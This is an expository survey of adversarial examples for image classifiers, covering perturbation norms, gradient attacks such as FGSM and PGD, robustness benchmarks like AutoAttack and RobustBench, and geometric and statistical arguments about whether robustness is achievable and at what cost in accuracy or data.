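# Can a learned classifier be made unbreakable under small input changes? Robustness, its cost, and the antifragile alternative

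## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or e-mails into spam and legitimate mail. A learned classifier derives its rule from labelled examples rather than from a programmer. It can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong, although the change is too small to matter to a person and leaves the true label the same.

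Researchers disagree about whether this weakness can be removed without unacceptable trade-offs. Some think it is unavoidable, and others think it can be removed but that the trade-offs are too great. Some expect better training to remove it, while others settle for proofs that cover a specified set of changes. A smaller group would rather build systems that improve when attacked. How much each group can claim depends on how it defines a small change and measures the damage.

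Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong class l, and searched for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. They produced adversarial examples for every sample they tried on all the networks they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

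They compared purposeful changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A purposeful change averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the network still classified 51% of the digits correctly, even though they were hardly readable. So the network tolerated large changes in most directions, but small changes in a few directions were enough to make it fail.

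Deliberate evasion is older than this. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam e-mail past a linear filter without making the message unreadable.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

Researchers define a "small" change by choosing a norm, which measures its size, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size the attacker may use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

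An ordinary digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker raise or lower every one of those numbers by at most eight, about 3% of the range. This is the usual budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker can change 3,072 numbers at once.

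The usual ℓ2 budget on the same pictures is 0.5, which allows one value to change by half its full range, or all 3,072 values to change by about 2.3 levels each. Some changes are within the ℓ∞ budget but exceed the ℓ2 budget, and vice versa, so a robustness result under one norm does not establish robustness under the other.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes these thresholds as chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary picture inside the budget. This is an assumption about the data, since nobody relabels each altered picture.

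The budget is one part of a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. Biggio and Roli organise it by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks similarly. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its trained parameters. One with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the model's answers. (Some attackers corrupt the training data instead, a separate problem called poisoning.) Most robustness research assumes white-box access, partly because it is the worst case and partly because keeping the model secret helps less than one would hope. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples built for one network also fooled others, even networks trained on entirely different pictures.

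A robustness claim is nearly impossible to check without a threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a template for a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 (8/255), against an attacker with full white-box access.

### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples using only a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Adding a change η to the input x moves the score from w·x to w·x + w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, which lets each value change by at most ε, the score rises most when values with positive weights increase by ε and values with negative weights decrease by ε. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn.

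A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 values. With weights of size m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each value contributes only about 0.0003 to the shift, but the contributions all point the same way and add up to about 0.96. If the same changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, about 0.017. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore produce a shift about 55 times larger, a factor of √n, with changes of the same size. If the weights keep their size, this advantage grows as pictures get larger. Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the answer depends on how far the original score was from the threshold.

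Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and so train easily. Their main evidence was that a crude attack which treats the network as linear works very well. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.25, it raised the error of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%. This budget is large, but the digits stay legible because they are nearly pure black and white. Training the second network on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, which fits the argument that random changes tend to cancel out.

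This supports the linear account without proving it, since following the slope can also work on a curved surface. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" points out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can represent a function that stays flat around each training example and still tells the classes apart. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

### Attacks, and robustness as a min-max problem

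Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network's answer on input x gets further from the correct label y. An attacker runs the same machinery the other way, holding θ fixed and changing x to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each input value would raise it. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

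$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The many-step version, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value.

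Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one expression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

D is the distribution of inputs x and their labels y, E is the average over D, S is the set of changes the threat model allows, and δ is the change the attacker picks. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the search for parameters that do well despite it. Adversarial training attempts this search by attacking the training inputs afresh at every step. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no allowed change does any harm.

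Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This was a reasonable inference about the networks they examined, but it rests on a search, which can miss inputs with higher loss.

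### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the strongest attack within the budget that the evaluators tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has shown that no change within the budget alters the model's correct answer.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right. Attacks break 350 of those, and a certificate proves that 400 others can't be broken by any allowed change. Clean accuracy is then 90%, measured robust accuracy 55% and certified accuracy 40%. The remaining 150 pictures were neither broken nor certified, so the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%. Calculating it exactly is impractical. Croce and colleagues note that the computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known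 method stays fast as the problem grows.

Some certificates are deterministic, while others hold only with a stated high probability. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote, gives the second kind. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore reports an "approximate" certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies out to a given radius.

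Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrate this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network is extremely confident, the usual loss becomes so flat that its gradient is rounded to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. They divided the output scores of such a CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which changes none of its decisions because the highest score stays the highest. This restored the gradients, and the same attack then gave a much lower, more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

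Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, and one of these uses a new loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries to the model instead of gradients. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best conventional PGD setting with the usual loss and 48.53% under the new PGD with the new loss. When Croce and Hein ran the full set on more than 50 models from 35 papers, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

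RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues rerun the evaluation themselves, and they lower a model's listed robust accuracy whenever an outside attack reduces it further. They exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop for each answer, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust. The exclusions make the leaderboard more trustworthy but also narrower, since they rule out randomised smoothing.

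Passing these tests does not prove that a model is robust. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences. RobustBench also asks for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist of evaluation mistakes, warns that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation.

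### The classifier that nobody can break

People want a classifier to be both stable and accurate, but stability alone is easy to get. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly stable because no attack can change its answer. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes robustness from robust correctness. A model is robust around an input if it gives the same answer throughout the allowed set, and robustly correct if that answer is also right. On CIFAR-10, the cat program is robust around every picture but robustly correct only on the 10% that show cats.

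*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides robust error, the share of inputs that are already wrong or that an attacker can make wrong, into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share the model already gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the line where its answer changes. The paper gives an example in which the classifier with the least natural error has the most boundary error. Inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, since every point is within reach of the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% for both, so it is more robust, though less accurate.

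The example is contrived, though, because the conflict comes from a budget as wide as the classes themselves. A point that moves into the next stripe belongs to the other class, so the changed input is not an adversarial example in the sense defined above. Finding out whether natural classes are ever that close together requires examining real data.

### What "unbreakable" could mean

Only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can be unbreakable on all possible inputs. With any other image classifier, a picture it labels a cat, for example, can be turned into one it labels a dog by changing one colour value by one level at a time. The label must change at some step, and the picture just before that step breaks under a change of 1/255 to one number. Most pictures along the way are meaningless blends, so it makes more sense to require robustness on inputs that occur in practice,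 and usually only on most of them. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. A model at 70% still fails on three test pictures in ten, and an attacker who is free to choose the picture will choose one that fails.

Robustness also depends on the set of changes considered. Robustness within 8/255 does not imply robustness to rotation or shifted colours, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Coping with the ordinary drift of real data does not guarantee robustness either. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, remarks that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural shifts in the data do not imply.

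"Unbreakable" may also mean that nobody has broken the model yet, or that someone has proved nobody can within the budget. In the example of the 1,000 pictures, the robustness figures for these two meanings differed by 15 percentage points.

It may also mean unbreakable in exchange for lower clean accuracy, more computing or more data. Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues' training method has a setting that weighs natural error against boundary error, which gives direct control over how much accuracy is given up. In the striped example, one extreme of this setting leads to the perfectly accurate classifier that an attacker can always fool, and the other to the classifier that always answers "positive".

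## The view that small-change errors are unavoidable in high dimensions

The most pessimistic view is that no training method will remove adversarial examples, because they follow from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. The argument doesn't depend on how neural networks work. In high dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny, so if a classifier's mistakes make up even 1% of the space, almost every input has a mistake nearby. The mathematics is solid, but people disagree about whether photographs meet its assumptions.

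### Concentration of measure

If we pick a random point on a sphere of radius 1 and call any direction north, the point's height h above the equator is between −1 and 1. On an ordinary globe, every height is equally likely. In n dimensions, h is one of n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so h² averages 1/n and h is typically about 1/√n in size. When n is large, h closely follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the standard deviation is 0.018, so about 95% of the surface lies within 0.036 of the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, where the measure of a set is the share of the surface it covers. Because any direction can be north, the same is true of every equator.

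Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and all its errors sit in a cap around the north pole. On a globe, that cap would start at height 0.98, and its edge would be 1.37 from the equator along the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, so little of the surface is near the pole that the cap must extend almost to the equator to cover 1%. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap begins at a height of 2.33/√3072, or about 0.042. A typical point is near the equator, so it is about 0.042 from an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

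Making the classifier more accurate helps very little, because cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, to one in a million, only doubles the distance. The cap then begins 4.75 standard deviations up, at 0.086.

Moving the errors elsewhere doesn't help either, because of the isoperimetric inequality. Its familiar form is that a ball has the least surface area of all shapes with a given volume. The version for a sphere is that, of all sets with a given measure, a cap grows the least when every point within a distance ε of the set is added. A cap is therefore the best arrangement of errors for a defender, since any other arrangement of the same measure puts the errors at least as close to a random point on average.

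The distance of 0.042 is a fraction of the sphere's radius, so it must be multiplied by the radius before it can be compared with a perturbation budget. Suppose that pictures filled a sphere on which each value typically lay a quarter of its range from the centre. The radius would be 0.25 × √3072, about 13.9, and the distance to a 1% error set would be 0.58. This distance would be the same at any resolution, because the radius grows as √n while the fraction shrinks as 1/√n. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could fool this 1%-error classifier on at least 37% of inputs. For a classifier wrong once in a million, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.3%. So even if pictures did fill a sphere, the geometry would not rule out an extremely accurate classifier being robust at that budget.

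### An experiment on two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first released as *Adversarial Spheres*) tested the argument on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs were random points on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. In the main experiment the spheres had 500 dimensions. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and trained on 50 million points.

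The trained classifier made no errors on 20 million new points. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so the true label could not change. They still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

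They also proved that the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. This bound comes from the same cap calculation and holds for any model. An error rate of one in ten million would allow an average distance of about 0.23 in 500 dimensions, not far above the 0.18 they measured. They then trained 60 networks, covering three designs and five sizes of training set. The largest design had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its errors were about as far away as the geometry allowed. On this problem, then, the networks had no special weakness beyond making some errors, and moving those errors much further away would require making far fewer of them.

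But a classifier can also make no errors. The rule "inner sphere if the length is below 1.15" classifies every point on both spheres correctly, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it. One of the three designs, a network that squares its hidden values, learned a perfect solution from 50 million points. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients, and the network classifies every point correctly if each coefficient lies between 1/1.69 and 1. When trained on only a million points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside that range and it had adversarial examples. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker could find the points where they didn't.

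When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different robust classifier for the same task, built from the distances between data points. The two-sphere problem therefore supports the claim that a classifier with some errors has them nearly everywhere, but it doesn't show that errors have to exist.

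### A bound on every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, removed that condition by making assumptions about the classes instead of the errors. Their simplest theorem puts the inputs on a sphere in n dimensions. The classifier must give every point a label, and it may be as accurate as anyone likes. Choose a class c whose label covers at most half the sphere, which is true of at least one class whenever there are two or more. Let V_c be the density of that class at its densest point, divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the sphere. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

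$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\right)$$

The proof uses the fact that points with labels other than c cover at least half the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of them cover at least as much as a half-sphere grown by ε, which in high dimensions is nearly the whole sphere. In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the remaining region, where a point of class c would be safe, is at most about one seven-millionth of the surface. (On a globe, growing a half-sphere by 0.1 only brings it to 55%.) At most V_c times that share of the class's members can lie in the safe region.

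The strength of the bound depends on V_c, the class's peak density relative to an even spread. If V_c is 100, almost all of the class is still vulnerable. If it is eight million, the whole class could fit in the safe part, and the bound no longer shows that any of it is vulnerable. A value that large is plausible because density is a product over thousands of dimensions.

This is easier to see in the version of the theorem for pictures. Each value in a picture runs from 0 to 1, so pictures lie in a cube. For ℓ2 changes of size ε, the share of a class that is vulnerable or already misclassified is at least 1 − U_c · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), where U_c is the peak density of the class in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1, so at ε = 1 the share is at least 99.97%, but pictures from such a class would look like television static. If each of the 3,072 values instead keeps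 to 99% of its range, U_c rises to about 26 trillion, and the bound guarantees nothing for any ε below about 2.1. If each value keeps to half its range, the bound guarantees nothing below about 18, which is a large change in a cube whose opposite corners are only 55 apart.

This weakness comes partly from measuring density against the whole cube. If every class were spread over the same smaller cube, the proof would work again inside it, with shorter distances. The theorem fails when each class has a small region of its own.

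For the ℓ∞ norm, the simple bound guarantees nothing at the usual budget of 8/255, even for a class of images of pure static. A tighter version from Shafahi and colleagues guarantees that at least 13% of a class is vulnerable at that budget if the class fills exactly a tenth of the cube. They also construct sets that nearly attain their ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof could not strengthen it much.

The theorem also counts label changes that are not errors, because Shafahi and colleagues call a point vulnerable if any point within ε gets a different label, whether or not that label is correct there. Suppose one class fills the northern half of the sphere and another the southern half. A perfect classifier exists, V_c is only 2, and nearly every point is within 0.1 of the equator. An attacker who pushes a point across the equator changes its true class, as with the stripes in the previous section.

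Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the same reasoning, applying concentration of measure to attacks on the training data as well as to altered inputs. Dohmatob also extended the result from spheres and cubes to data on more general curved spaces.

Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because every problem has some limit on robustness and the limit depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength. They also argued against blaming dimension alone. If each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the image has b² times as many dimensions, but the attacker's task is no easier, because the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the image's Euclidean length.

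They then compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10 classes being more varied and spread out, which makes U_c smaller. That fits the theorem, but they measured particular trained networks, and CIFAR-10 may also just be harder to learn.

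### Networks with random weights

Another group of theorems makes assumptions about the network's weights rather than about how the data are distributed. Earlier papers proved that fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks with random weights.

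Daniely's proof also uses the isoperimetric inequality. If the first layer's weights are random with no preferred direction, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a new network. For networks whose activation functions are symmetric about zero, the answer is positive on half of all rotated copies of an input and negative on the other half. Because each half is a large set, the inequality implies that almost every copy lies close to one with the opposite answer. The proof shows that this nearby copy exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

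*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that a smaller change than previously proved is enough, and gives a way to find it. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the network's yes-or-no answer with probability at least 0.95 over the random draw of the weights. If most of the input's values are well away from zero, the step is of order ‖x‖/√N, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and N is its number of values. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same √N advantage for a linear classifier, and no attack can improve on this order even when the classifier is linear and random.

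The proof rests on three estimates that each hold with high probability for a random network. The network's output at x is at most a constant a in absolute value. Its gradient at x has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length remains at least 2C/3. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

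The result assumes Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function. The smoothness requirement excludes the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has a corner there. The number of channels, or values stored at each position, must also not grow too much from one layer to the next. Image networks fit this condition badly because their first layer commonly goes from three colour channels to dozens. The constants are unspecified, so the result can't be used to calculate a distance for an actual network.

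More importantly, "most" in the title means most random draws of the weights, as in a network before training. Such a network has learned nothing, so its answer is no more correct before the step than after it. The theorem shows that the sensitivity is present before training, but not whether training can remove it. On the two-sphere problem, the squaring network reached a perfect solution through ordinary training, but Daniely cites proofs that some trained two-layer networks still have adversarial examples.

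### Data that fill almost none of the space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) give the main reply to the geometric theorems in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They accept the isoperimetric inequality and the reasoning built on it, but deny that V_c and U_c are modest for natural data. If natural images of each class are concentrated in a very small part of the space, their peak density is very high, and the last step of Shafahi and colleagues' proof no longer gives a useful bound.

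They illustrate this on the same sphere. One class lives in a cap of radius 0.1 around a point P, with its members' distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Almost all of the cap's area is near its rim, so this spacing makes the class extremely dense around P, and V_c is infinite. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut along the rim separates the two. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can reach the rim from only a tenth of the first class and from almost none of the second. The first class's safe region still has almost no area, as the isoperimetric inequality requires, but it contains most of the class.

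Pal and colleagues also proved that something like this must happen whenever robustness is possible. If any classifier is robust to ℓ2 changes of size ε on nearly all inputs in n dimensions, then at least one class must have nearly all its members in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). This is because high-dimensional shapes have almost all their volume near the surface. Removing a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume. Robustly classified points must lie in what remains of their label's region after removing a layer of thickness ε.

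This kind of crowding is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could crowd into the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists under a stronger condition, that the small regions of different classes are at least about 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. Their proof doesn't give a general way to find that classifier, and they note that the earlier theorems still hold for data that are spread out.

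Pal and colleagues infer that natural images may meet the concentration condition, because people and some certified classifiers are fairly robust on them. The inference is reasonable, but using it to argue that robust classifiers exist would be circular. Gilmer and colleagues provide more direct evidence from MNIST, where they looked for a version of their own theorem. Unlike points on a sphere, handwritten digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. By placing hypothetical errors far out along the direction of greatest variation, they constructed an error set with a measure of 1% at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had its nearest errors at 1.3. On MNIST, then, the error rate alone cannot prove that errors must be as close as they are in actual networks. Zhao likewise judges that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical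 adversarial examples by itself.

Shafahi and colleagues offer one defense of the geometric view. They point out that adding a little random noise to every picture thickens a thin surface of data until its density is finite, which allows their theorem to apply. The theorem does apply, but the density of a slightly thickened surface is still extremely high, so the bound gives no useful limit for small changes.

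*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a better answer, because its theorem doesn't require the data to fill the space. It assumes that a smooth function turns d random numbers into a picture, as many image generators do, so the pictures can lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The result depends on d and on the function's Lipschitz constant L, the most the picture can change per unit of change in the random numbers. For any classifier that gives no label to more than half the pictures, more than 80% of pictures are within 2L of one with a different label. After rescaling, a typical picture has a length of about √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, changing a picture by about 2% of its length is therefore enough for an attacker to change the label of most pictures. With d = 100 the figure is 20%, which is not a small change.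 Data on a lower-dimensional surface are therefore still vulnerable to small changes if that surface has thousands of dimensions.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) also assumes that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. The surface is smooth and has m dimensions, and the data have a density on it. The paper further assumes that the classifier's score and the smallest change needed to fool it both vary continuously, along with some other regularity conditions. Its main growth law describes how many more inputs become vulnerable when the attacker's budget rises by a small amount t. In each uniform part of the surface, the increase is proportional to t^γ, with γ = (m − k)/β. Here k is the number of directions along the surface in which the required change stays level, and β describes how steeply it rises in the others. In the ordinary case, k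 is m − 1 and β is 1, so vulnerability grows in proportion to the budget. If β is instead 2, because the required change rises only with the square of the distance, the increase is proportional to √t, which is much faster for small t. The constants depend on the model and the data, so the law gives a rate of growth but no minimum amount of vulnerability.

Fawzi and colleagues' bound does set a minimum for small-change errors, but it depends on the generating function being smooth both within and across classes. Their theorem allows the function to jump, and if it jumps from cats to dogs without producing anything in between, the bound gives no minimum for changes smaller than the jump. The geometric case against robust classifiers therefore depends on the assumption that natural classes have no such gaps between them, which people can measure.

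## The view that robustness is possible but costs too much

If natural classes have gaps between them, a robust classifier exists, but it may still be impractical to build or use. It might be less accurate on ordinary inputs, need far more training examples, require a much larger network, or take more computation to find than anyone could supply. Theorists have proved limits of all four kinds. Each proof concerns a mathematical model of data or learning, so how well it applies to photographs depends on how closely they fit the model.

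### Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. The input's first value, the reliable feature, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other d values are weak features. Each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at a small number η for one class and −η for the other.

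Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature predicts the correct label only 51.2% of the time. Their average, though, is centered 0.03 to the correct side of zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This puts the average of these features 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, so a classifier that relies on the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it.

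The theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine the features in cleverer ways. When an attacked input has label +1 and its reliable feature is right, its weak features look like those of the −1 class. The whole input then looks exactly like an unaltered −1 input whose reliable feature is wrong, so a classifier can't tell the two apart. If it answers −1, it gets the unaltered input right and the attacked one wrong.

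The reliable feature is misleading in 5% of unaltered inputs. A classifier with 1% clean error can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it withstands the attack on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose reliable feature is right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. Each additional point of clean error raises this limit by 19 points, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

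In this example, clean accuracy falls by about five points, while robust accuracy rises from almost nothing to 95%. Many users would accept that tradeoff. More data can't reduce the loss of clean accuracy, because the cap holds even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly. The training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training finds the classifier that scores 95% on both.

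The example works only if the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, because otherwise a classifier could use that feature alone and classify every input correctly. The attack is also so thorough that someone who knew the exact distribution, but not that an attacker had changed the inputs, would pick the wrong class for most of them. Adversarial photographs don't have that effect on people. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people look like a counterexample, but reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle features that people ignore.

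They also looked for the same pattern in real data, using linear classifiers on MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. This is decent evidence that the mechanism operates outside the constructed task. But neither this result nor the drop in clean accuracy that deep networks usually show after adversarial training establishes that a better kind of classifier would face the same choice.

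*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) does not assume a particular data model. Its argument for classifiers is that if a change within the budget ε alters the classifier's answer on an input, either the original answer or the new one must be wrong. Clean error and robust error must therefore add up to at least the share of inputs whose answer can be changed this way. If that share is 60% and clean error is 5%, robust error is at least 55%.

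Bahmani proves a similar inequality for a function f that outputs a number or a set of class probabilities:

$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{6}\, L_\varepsilon(f)$$

R is the average loss on unaltered inputs, and R_ε is the average loss after the worst change within the budget. L_ε measures sharpness as the squared size of the largest change in output an attacker can cause at an input, averaged over all inputs. In linear regression, for example, an attacker can shift the prediction by ε times the size of the weights, and robustness fails once that shift is large compared with the random noise in the labels.

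If no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, robustness requires giving up some accuracy. The inequality holds for any data, including photographs, but nobody has shown that photographs meet this condition. Showing that today's accurate networks are not smooth would not be enough, because the condition covers every nearly optimal predictor, including those nobody has trained. In some data models, the tradeoff disappears. Bahmani describes a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi for inputs generated from a few hidden variables. If the hidden signal is strong enough relative to the attack, the most accurate classifier's extra loss under attack vanishes as the number of dimensions grows.

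### More training data

The best-known result on the extra data that robustness requires comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues' *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In one of its tasks, the inputs form two round Gaussian clouds with opposite centres, and the learner has to separate them with a line. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022), robust learning on this task under ℓ∞ attacks needs more examples than ordinary learning by a factor of order √d, where d is the number of values in an input.

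A worked case shows where the factor comes from. Let d be 3,072, let every value of the two centres be +1 or −1, and add noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 to each value. A learner sees a single example and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. Those weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 3,072 values, so the classifier gets about 99% of new inputs right. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5, about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, cuts that to about 1%. The attack shifts the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so noisy weights help the attacker even though they do little harm on ordinary inputs. If the learner instead averages 14 examples to set the weights, the noise in them shrinks and accuracy against the same attack rises to about 99%.

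Fourteen examples are enough for this simple averaging rule at these settings. The theorem applies to every learning method, and the gap grows with dimension. But the theorem is about Gaussian clouds, and learning to classify photographs takes far more than one example.

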